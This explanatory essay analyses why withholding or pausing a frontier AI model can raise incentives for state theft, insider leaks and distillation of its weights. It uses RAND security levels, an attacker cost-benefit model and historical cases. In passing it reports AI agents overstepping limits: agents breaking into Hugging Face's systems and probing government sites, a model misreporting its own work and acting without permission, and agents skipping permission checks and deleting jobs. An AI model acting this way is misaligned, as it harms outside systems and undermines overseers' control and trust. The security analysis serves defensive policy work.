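# How pausing with a powerful AI model invites theft and insider leaks

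## What it means to pause with a powerful model in hand

In AI development, a pause means halting the release, use or further training of a model for safety reasons. For years the word appeared mainly in open letters. In 2026 companies began to pause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training its newest models twice within three months, and in late September it called off the release of a model it had already trained.

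A developer that pauses after training a powerful model has a new file to guard, which it would not have if it had paused before training. The file may be the most capable of its kind in the world, nobody outside can buy it, and the developer may have just publicly described it as dangerous. Rival companies and governments then have a reason to steal the file, and employees who think the pause is a mistake have a reason to leak it. The problem is worst for the leader, the developer whose best model is ahead of all others. Its lead is the time rivals would need to build an equal model themselves, and a successful theft would save them most of that time.

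### What the thief carries off

A model's weights are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, focuses on protecting the weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years of computing at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. GPT-4's weights occupy a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids paying for the chips, data and research needed to reproduce them independently.

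A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can duplicate the file and keep it on machines with no outside connection. The developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot switch off, correct or even monitor a model that runs on someone else's chips.

A thief who takes the weights also leaves most of the developer's safeguards behind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against misuse by hackers: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, automatic classifiers that screen the traffic, and later detection of abusive users. Only the refusals are in the weights, and further training can erode them. Anthropic (2026) describes two of its products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as configurations of a single model, one of which has extra safeguards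 that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those extra safeguards.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is a weak barrier because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The thief also needs skilled staff, which RAND does not list, to write the software that spreads so large a model over many chips and keeps it running. A rival laboratory or a major state has such people, while a lone employee with a grievance probably does not but could give the weights to someone who does.

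Chips matter more than one would expect from the price per word. A thief can put questions to a stolen model with a few servers, but needs a data centre to run thousands of copies as research assistants or hackers, as the leader can. The damage therefore depends heavily on who the thief is, because stealing the model doesn't provide the chips to run it at that scale.

### Theft, unauthorised access and distillation

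News reports often run together three ways of getting at another company's model, and a pause affects each of them differently.

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, either by breaking in or through somebody with access. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. The leak required no break-in, and RAND includes it in its count of one or arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

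Unauthorised access means using a model without permission while its weights stay with the developer. A common example is criminals running a commercial model on a stolen cloud account and leaving the owner with the bill. The harm can be serious, but the developer can end it by closing the account.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which usually produces an imperfect copy. In 2023 a Stanford group had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 worked examples, then trained a small version of LLaMA on them for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's model did. A distiller needs only the other model's outputs, which any paying customer can collect, even if the terms of service forbid it.

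If a developer keeps a model off the market, rivals can't distil it in the ordinary way, by buying its answers and training on them. Unauthorised access also becomes harder because there are fewer accounts to steal. The weights can still be stolen for as long as the file exists. A rival that would have settled for distilling a released model must now steal, or wait until it can build its own.

### Four ways of holding back

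"Pausing" a model can mean not releasing it generally, limiting it to the developer's own staff, no longer using it at all, or no longer training it. A company can do one of these without the others.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model withheld from general release on safety grounds. On 28 September 2026 the company dropped its plan to release the model in October, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside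 tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would focus on the safety of later models, which it expected to be more capable still. In these statements, OpenAI did not say whether its own staff went on using the model.

A developer can also withhold a model from the public while giving selected customers access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it has a model, which it calls "Model 2", for internal use only. Staff use it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. According to figures relayed in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a combined index of benchmarks, or about a month's progress, and scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos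 5, on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced a slowdown in August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, which fits this explanation. Thezvi lists danger among the plausible reasons for withholding Model 2, but nothing on record shows that Anthropic withheld it as a safety pause.

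It is rarer for a developer to stop using a model entirely, and the nearest example is partial. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one and let each resume when it judged the new controls adequate. In mid-August a significant share of the work on Astra, the model line to which GPT-6.1 later belonged, was still paused, but some Astra training and testing had continued throughout.

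The same episode is the best example of a halt in training. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as OpenAI reported a few days later. Within a month, the company halted training again after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. This time it gave no date and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI added that it expected to have to pause again.

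The four decisions differ greatly in how much they reduce the attack surface, meaning all the machines, people and connections through which a thief could reach the weights. A developer that stops training but keeps selling the model leaves its attack surface almost unchanged. Restricting the model to internal use removes customers from the attack surface but leaves the staff, the research clusters and, increasingly, the AI agents that work there. Only a developer that stops using a model entirely can take the weights off its working machines and put them into isolated storage. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online, and notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. A pause can lift that constraint only if the company stops both selling and using the model.

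### Measuring protection

RAND grades the protection of model weights at five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level is likely to stop.

- **SL1** is likely to stop amateurs.
- **SL2** is likely to stop professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or who are not after this target in particular.
- **SL3** is likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, an insider being anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, including contractors and suppliers' staff.
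- **SL4** is likely to stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, chiefly the intelligence services of leading states.
- **SL5** is likely to stop most of the operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority.

SL4 and SL5 involve much the same attackers, and differ mainly in how badly those attackers want the model. If a pause moves a model up a foreign intelligence service's list of targets, the developer may need a higher level of security even though neither the model nor its defences have changed. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

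### The argument in five steps

The case that pausing invites theft can now be set out in order.

1. Withholding a model raises a rival's gain from theft, because the rival can neither buy access to the model nor distil it.
2. A pause reveals that there is something to steal.
3. A pause gives some insiders a motive to leak, either because they oppose it or because they stand to lose by it.
4. Exposure adds up over time, since every further month gives thieves and leakers another chance.
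5. So a pause needs stronger security than ordinary operation.

The premises are separate claims, and they do not apply equally to the two models of 2026. The first applies to Model 2 as much as to GPT-6.1 Astra, because a thief does not care why a company keeps a model to itself. The second applies to Model 2 to some extent, because Anthropic disclosed the model's existence even though it had not paused. The third applies much less, because Anthropic never planned a launch of Model 2, so employees had no cancellation to resent.

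The premises support the conclusion less firmly than they appear to, because none of them concerns how easy the weights are to reach. The first three are about how hard people will try to get the weights, and the fourth is about how long they have. Ordinary operation is already risky, since a model on sale runs on many servers that answer requests from the internet. A developer that used a pause to close most of those routes to the weights might face more determined thieves and still be less likely to lose the weights in any given month. The conclusion is strongest where the company stops selling the model but keeps using it as before, because rivals then have a motive to steal it and much of the opportunity remains. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with what a rival state stands to gain.

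## Why a withheld model attracts state espionage

A government that wants the abilities of a foreign AI model usually has easier options than stealing it. Its companies can pay for access, train on the model's answers, download an open model that is nearly as good, or take longer and build their own. Theft makes sense only when it beats the best of these options by enough to justify the effort and risk. Withholding a model rules out paying for access and training on its answers.

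### The attacker's calculation

Let V be the value of the stolen model to the attacker, and A the value of the best alternative, whether that is paid access, distillation, an open model or the attacker's own training. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c its cost, including the risk of being caught. An attacker who tries gets V with probability p, falls back on A otherwise, and pays c in either case, so the expected result is pV + (1 − p)A − c. An attacker who does not try simply has A. Trying is the better choice when

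p × (V − A) > c

The left side is the attacker's expected gain. It depends on the gap between V and A, so even a very valuable model is not worth stealing if something almost as valuable is for sale.

Some invented numbers show how withholding changes the result.

| | Released model | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stolen model (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best alternative (A) | 70 | 10 |
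| Chance of success (p) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain, p × (V − A) | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of the attempt (c) | 12 | 12 |
| Does the attack pay? | No | Yes |

The withheld model is harder to steal, but it is the only one worth attacking. Withholding the model cuts the attacker's chance of success, p, by a third but triples the gap between V and A, from 30 to 90. An attack is worthwhile only if p is at least c / (V − A), which is 12/30, or 0.4, for the released model and 12/90, or about 0.13, for the withheld one.

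Companies can make the same calculation, and one whose share price depended on having the best model might attempt the theft if it expected to escape detection. But a company that is caught risks legal action and lost customers. An intelligence service has little to fear from a lawsuit and already employs skilled hackers. It can also use a stolen model for hacking or surveillance, which may be worth more to its government than any commercial product. States thus tend to have a higher V and a lower c, as long as they have the chips to run what they steal.

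### Fewer machines, fewer people

The obvious objection is that a withheld model sits on fewer machines and fewer people can reach it, so p should fall. Anthropic's own inventory shows how much release adds to the attack surface. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as running on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own service. It listed a separate group of models as internal only. Every outside platform brings its own data centres, administrators and suppliers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, makes the point that a company's weights are at most as secure as the computing providers that host them. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments.)

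Taking a model off those platforms removes many routes to the weights, but a developer that keeps using it heavily for research still needs large clusters and may rent them from the same providers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

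Internal clusters also have weaknesses. According to the blog, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company noticed because of the deletions. Nobody stole anything, but the episode shows that a company can withhold a model from the market and still not see everything that happens where the model is kept.

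A withheld model does not automatically get better protection. In February, Anthropic's controls included a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which make copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice. The company designed these measures to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It said defending against states, or against insiders with real access to the systems that handle weights, would take more investment than it had yet made. Rud.is reports that states were still out of scope in August, and that Anthropic said no frontier developer could stop them. Thezvi complains that this standard also applies to Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model, whose theft he thinks would be "extremely bad".

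So withholding lowers p, but by an unknown amount and from an unknown starting point. The formula still shows how far p must fall for withholding to make theft less attractive. In the example, an attack on the released model has an expected gain of 9. An attack on the withheld model has a smaller expected gain only if p is below 0.10, since 0.10 × 90 = 9. Below that point, withholding makes theft less attractive whatever the attacker's costs. In general, p must fall by a larger factor than V − A rises. If withholding triples V − A, it must cut p by more than two thirds.

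Isolated storage could plausibly achieve this. Success is much less plausible if the developer keeps running the model across its research clusters.

Whether withholding the model raises or lowers the chance of theft also depends on the attacker's costs. If p is still 0.3 for the released model and 0.2 for the withheld one, an attacker with costs above 18 attacks neither. An attacker with costs between 9 and 18 attacks only the withheld model, so the pause raises the chance of theft from zero to 20%. An attacker with costs below 9 would attack in either case, so withholding the model lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 20%.

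A pause therefore increases the risk of theft most from governments that could attempt it but are for now content to let their companies distil released models. If an intelligence service is already trying to steal everything it can from the leading laboratories, the extra motive changes little, and the pause helps by reducing the attack surface.

This comparison understates the developer's risk because it treats p, the attack's chance of success, as fixed. Attackers can raise p by spending more, for example on unknown software flaws or on recruiting an employee. Suppose that good security cuts p to 0.1 for an attack that costs 12. The expected gain from attacking the withheld model is then 9, which is less than the cost. If the attacker can triple p to 0.3 by spending 24, the expected gain rises to 27 and exceeds the cost. The same operation against the released model would have an expected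 gain of only 9, so nobody would spend 24 on it. A developer that judges its security by the attacks it faced while the model was on sale may therefore overestimate how safe the model is after withdrawal.

### What rivals do when they can get access

The best evidence of how valuable the alternatives are comes from distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies counted billions of tokens and millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 different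 American models, among them Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced that Anthropic sold.

The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also addressed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, which had persuaded many investors that frontier models could be cheap. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that this figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If so, distillation and independent training are not really separate alternatives. A laboratory that relies on the outputs of American models for its training data would also find its own next model harder to build, so A would fall further than the loss of access alone suggests.

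These accusations come from one side in a rivalry. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed them as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures suggest how determined the distillers were. In February 2026 the company described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax's was the largest, with more than 13 million exchanges. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The September advisory describes operators whose systems automatically switched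 to another route when a provider blocked the first.

This fits the formula well. The laboratories worked hard to keep a cheap alternative open, which suggests that A was high, and they moved quickly from one form of access to the next. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A company that can do this has little reason to risk a break-in.

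There is less evidence about what happens when access disappears. In September Anthropic said it had found distillation campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, all directed at models on general sale and none at Mythos, its restricted line. It said Moonshot had forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). A company can no longer do this once the model it relies on is withdrawn from sale.

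Apart from a case of unauthorised access to Mythos in April, restricting a model does seem to stop distillers from reaching it. That does not mean they turn to theft, and none of these accounts describes a laboratory that lost access to a model and then tried to steal its weights. Mythos 5 is also a poor test, because anyone who distilled Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, was already getting much of what Mythos 5 could offer. And if a state had stolen weights, outsiders might well not know.

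### Closing the other routes

Anthropic expects stealing a model's weights to become comparatively more attractive as it makes other ways of using the model without safeguards harder. Its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by rud.is, gives three examples of such measures: stricter checks on customers' identities, limits on accounts whose traffic it does not store, and defences against distillation.

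Anthropic bases this forecast on incentives and cites no incident to support it. The forecast still deserves some weight, because the company is admitting a side effect of measures it promotes as improvements.

Defences against distillation can lower A without the developer withholding the model. Anthropic gives users only a summary of the model's reasoning. In Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text between tool uses, since that text is especially useful for training an imitator. To test these measures, the company trained base models on transcripts of real use. With the defences on, the imitators gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

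In the example, attacking the released model becomes worthwhile once A drops from 70 to below 60, because at 60 the expected gain (0.3 × 40) equals the cost of 12. Defences against distillation could lower A that much while the model stays on sale and its attack surface stays the same size. In one way, this is worse for the developer than withholding the model, which puts some machines out of attackers' reach. Comparing a pause with "normal operation" can therefore mislead, since a careful company's normal operation already includes steps that make theft more tempting.

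How much a pause adds to the motive for theft also depends on what the attacker wants the model for. A company that wants a coding assistant can get most of the value of Fable 5 by paying for it. An intelligence service that wants a hacking tool can't, because the safeguards on Fable 5 block much of that work. The model is already partly withheld from that service, so a full pause would take less away from it than from the company. The service could get around some of the safeguards through distillation, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep them. But defences against distillation seem to work best in coding and hacking, the skills such a service would most want to copy.

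Some observers expect states to become more involved as the methods get harder. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called the methods that Chinese actors use to take American AI "inherently escalatory". He expected the escalation to end in substantial support from China's national security services. The formula would predict this if companies lost their cheap options, because a company can run a distillation campaign by itself but may need an intelligence service's skills to steal well-protected weights.

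### Why one developer draws the effort

A spy agency has a limited number of first-rate hackers and well-placed agents, and it will assign them where it expects to gain the most. Once it has the best model, the second best adds almost nothing. If one of five laboratories has a model that the agency can't get any other way, the agency has little reason to divide its effort evenly among them, so a leader that pauses alone should expect most of the agency's attention.

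If several developers withhold models of similar quality, the agency needs to steal only one. It can target the model with the weakest protection, so strong security at the leading developer wouldn't stop it from getting the capability. A joint pause would spread the agency's attention across more developers, but the outcome would still depend on the least secure participant.

Rivals that continue to sell their models make the leader safer from theft. In the example, the withheld model attracts an attack because the attacker's best alternative, A, is worth only 10, which is realistic only if no model on the market is nearly as good. If the runner-up sells a model worth 80, and distilling it captures 70% of its value as before, A rises to 56. The expected gain from stealing the leader's model then drops to 0.2 × 44, or 8.8, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. If anyone can download an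 open model worth 85, the expected gain is only 3. At these odds and costs, theft is worthwhile only when A is below 40.

That condition is demanding, and the leader often did not meet it in 2026. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is already as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If so, a Chinese agency had little reason to steal Mythos 5. Yet Moonshot evidently thought Fable 5 worth distilling, which suggests that Chinese developers still thought Anthropic's models had something theirs lacked. A short lead also weakens the motive because theft takes time. If rivals will catch up in three months and a serious intrusion takes six to prepare, the agency will have an equivalent model before it finishes preparing.

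A small lead in capability can be a large lead in value. An AI system that can do research without human help may be worth many times more than one that almost can, because its owner can use it to build the next system. A state that wanted to speed up its AI research would therefore care more about Model 2's larger lead over Mythos 5 in research work than about its small lead on a general index, which by itself implies a weak motive for theft.

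### Aschenbrenner's case for state-proof laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a well-known argument on that possibility in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the knowledge of how to build its successors. He worried about the theft of a later model that could automate AI research. A government that stole those weights could start automating its own research at once, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world, and thought that agencies would then "pay any cost" to get into the laboratories. In the formula, V would become so large that no realistic c could deter an attack, so a defender could change only p.

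Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about p. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private company had completed a full crash programme, if China made the theft its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would require something close to a government project. The example requires a similar level, a p below 0.13 or 0.10, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. With V at 1,000 and the other figures unchanged, an attack would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about 1.2%.

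Aschenbrenner also saw why a model in internal use could be hard to protect. A company with an automated researcher would want to run as many copies as possible, so it would use the large clusters that normally serve customers. He feared that companies would guard these clusters less well than their training clusters. This is a strong argument against the claim that a withheld model is safe because it has fewer users. If the company runs thousands of copies internally, the attack surface may hardly shrink.

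He also worried about the theft of research secrets, the methods for building the next generation of models. In 2024 he thought protecting these was more urgent than protecting weights, and that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. A rival that has the methods can train a good model of its own, which raises A and makes stealing weights less tempting. But the methods also raise V, because a thief who has them can keep improving the stolen model.

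Two years later, Aschenbrenner's record is mixed. He predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much they leaked. Anthropic's statement of August 2026 confirms his complaint that private laboratories were not ready for state attackers. He was less accurate in expecting a few American companies to pull far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets got out, because distillation and open models have since helped others keep up. With decent alternatives available, stealing weights has been less necessary than he feared. A leader that withheld a much better model would bring back the conditions he described.

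Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese government did not yet fully believe in the importance of advanced AI, and so had not made its most extreme efforts to steal it. He took comfort in this, because it meant American security only had to keep ahead of China's level of interest. This is less reassuring for a company that has just announced that its newest model is too dangerous to release.

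## What announcing a pause tells a rival

A spy agency will not plan to steal a model it has never heard of. Announcing a pause can reveal that a capability is possible, what kind it is, who has it, and how long the model will stay where it is.

News that a capability is possible mainly helps a rival's own researchers. They no longer have to wonder whether it can be done, and their managers can justify spending more. Knowing what kind of capability it is helps both researchers and thieves. If a laboratory hears that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, it knows what to train and test for, and an intelligence service can estimate how useful the model would be to it.

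When a developer announces a pause, its name is most useful to a thief, who needs a target, and the length of the pause is useful to almost no one but a thief. An intelligence agency that expects a general release next month can wait and get access then. If it hears that the pause is open-ended, it knows it has time to recruit an employee or prepare an intrusion.

### A secret that lasted two months

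Google's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much a rival can do with the news that something exists. Its researchers had found a way to reduce the computing resources a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), published in March, gave the resources required for the attack but withheld the circuits, the detailed designs the computer would run. In their place, the researchers published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that someone has a solution without revealing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let others verify the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

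Two months later, a researcher in France matched Google's result. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave full designs that needed about 1.5% more qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) than Google's, but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. By September, an open contest had produced circuits with resource counts below some of Google's figures, according to *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), though the counting methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

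Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that refusing to share a solution draws attention to the problem, and in such a small field this could multiply the number of people working on it a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists can also be enough to find it. For example, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he thought they were homework. Finally, the announcement identifies the people whom a determined adversary could force to talk.

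The case probably overstates how much a rival can learn just from knowing that a result exists. Gidney's group had explained the key technique four months earlier in a paper on a different algorithm, and Schrottenloher worked from the group's earlier papers. The name on the announcement would help a thief, but here it also helped research, because it showed whose papers to read. Google's researchers also conceded that their proof revealed two features of the method.

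A frontier model is much harder to reproduce than a circuit. Schrottenloher needed insight and enough computing power to simulate his designs, but a developer that learns of a rival's powerful model still has to get the chips and data and train for months. Similar news would therefore speed up the developer's research less, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

### How far an announcement moves the estimate

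Suppose a rival state thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain laboratory has a model far ahead of anything on sale. If the laboratory has one, it will announce a pause with probability 0.5. If it does not, it might still announce a pause, with probability 0.05. Once the laboratory makes the announcement, Bayes' theorem gives the new estimate:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 / 0.095 ≈ 53%

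Counting laboratories gives the same answer. Suppose that of 1,000 laboratories in this position, 100 have the model and 50 of those announce a pause. The other 900 do not have it, but 45 of them announce a pause anyway. So 50 of the 95 announcements come from laboratories that have the model.

How much a rival can learn from an announced pause depends on how often laboratories announce pauses when they have nothing remarkable to protect. A laboratory may be behind schedule and prefer to call the delay a safety measure, or it may want publicity. It may also be withholding a model because the model behaves badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and bad behaviour alone does not make a model worth stealing.

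| What the rival observes | Probability if the laboratory has the model | Probability if it does not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause, where false alarms are rare | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| A pause, where companies often present routine delays as pauses | 0.5 | 0.20 | 22% |
| A pause, where companies use such claims as marketing regardless | 0.5 | 0.50 | 10% |
| No announcement, where false alarms are rare | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5.5% |

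An attacker who is unsure whether the model exists must multiply the expected gain from theft by the chance that it does. In the invented example of the withheld model, the expected gain was 18 and the cost 12, so an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker is at least two-thirds sure that the model exists. The announcement raises the attacker's estimate from 10% to 53%, which raises the expected gain from 1.8 to about 9.5. That is still too little to justify an attack, but any further clue that is 1.8 times as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't would raise the estimate to two-thirds. A test result from an outside partner or a careless remark by an employee could easily be that strong.

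An agency also does not have to fund the whole operation at once. It can first spend a little to find out whether the model is real, and it knows from the announcement which laboratory to investigate.

In the table, silence lowers the rival's estimate from 10% to 5.5%, because the rival knows that half of the laboratories with such a model would have announced a pause. If 95% of them announced one, silence would lower the estimate to about 0.6%. This helps a laboratory that stays silent while others are open, but the benefit cannot last if rivals notice that the laboratory had a dangerous model.

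Silence can also raise a rival's estimate that a laboratory is withholding something, if the laboratory normally releases models on a regular schedule. Suppose it usually releases one every quarter, and then a quarter passes without a release. If the chance of such a gap is 90% when the laboratory is withholding something and 30% when it is not, the rival's estimate rises from 10% to 25%.

### The journals that went quiet

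The best-known example of a rival noticing silence comes from the Second World War. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing research on chain reactions in uranium, for fear that Nazi Germany would use it. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how the attempt failed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared that others would publish first. It took more than a year for physicists' self-censorship to become fairly complete. By then journals had reported that splitting a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons, and that uranium-235 is the isotope that matters.

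Physicists had published so much about fission that their later silence was easy to notice. Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He looked through recent American, British and German journals and found no mention of fission. He correctly concluded that scientists in those countries were working on something they did not want to discuss. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, urging him to look into the uranium problem and complaining that the official responsible for science had ignored his earlier letters.

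The Soviet government already had better information than this letter, which popular accounts sometimes credit with starting the Soviet bomb programme. In the autumn of 1941 its agents in London had reported the findings of the MAUD Committee, the British scientific group that had judged an atomic bomb feasible. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service released documents on wartime atomic espionage dating from 1941 onward, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* calls the amount of detail in them extraordinary.

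Another Soviet scientist, V. A. Maslov, had raised the subject before Flyorov, urging the defence commissar in February 1941 to organise work on military uses of atomic energy. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, based his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Open publication had thus helped show Soviet physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and Flyorov inferred from its end that others were taking the possibility seriously.

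Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb in the 1940s, said it was still unclear why the government had reconsidered the project, but he thought Flyorov's letter might have played some part. In November 1942 Stalin asked four leading scientists how seriously to take the information he had received. They confirmed that the work was important and he ordered a project, though Pais writes that real work began only after the war in Europe ended.

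Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a secret existed and roughly who had it, but not how to build a bomb. An AI laboratory that stops publishing on one subject just after a breakthrough gives its rivals the same sort of clue. To avoid this, it would have to publish less before it had anything to hide, or keep publishing the routine papers and releases that outsiders expect.

### How Chinese commentators read the Mythos announcement

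Anthropic disclosed much more when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's existence had already leaked, but the company now said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public but would give selected organisations access for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, collected reactions from Chinese media and analysts.

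Most observers believed the claims about Mythos's abilities. ChinaTalk describes the mood as slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting the model. GeekPark, a technology outlet, published a defence of the decision not to release it. A security researcher interviewed under a pseudonym thought that Mythos would lower the skill needed for a cyberattack, and that it made sense to give large companies a head start.

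The sceptics mostly questioned Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, compared the arrangement to a protection racket in which the company advertises a threat and sells the defence. The commentary account Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic was genuinely concerned about safety but was also trying to establish higher prices. Mythos cost selected customers $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, about 67% more than the account's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article accused the company of trying to go public "by peddling fear", though nothing identifies the commenter as Chinese.

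Rivals could think that Anthropic was exploiting the danger of Mythos for profit and still conclude that the model was worth having. A commercial motive weakens the signal only if the company would have made the same claim without the model. Anthropic also offered evidence that would have been hard to fake, including a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos had found and patched in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Outside companies with access could check the model's abilities for themselves.

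Some of what Anthropic disclosed was useful to rival researchers. The company said some of the model's hacking abilities emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A competitor could infer that it might produce the same abilities by making its own models better at coding and reasoning, without discovering a special method.

Founder Park warned that if leading companies stopped selling their best models, lagging laboratories could no longer distil them and would struggle to learn how they worked. China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm, pointed out that Glasswing excluded Chinese security companies, which would have to find and fix the same flaws on their own. The analysts expected the gap between Chinese and foreign defences to widen.

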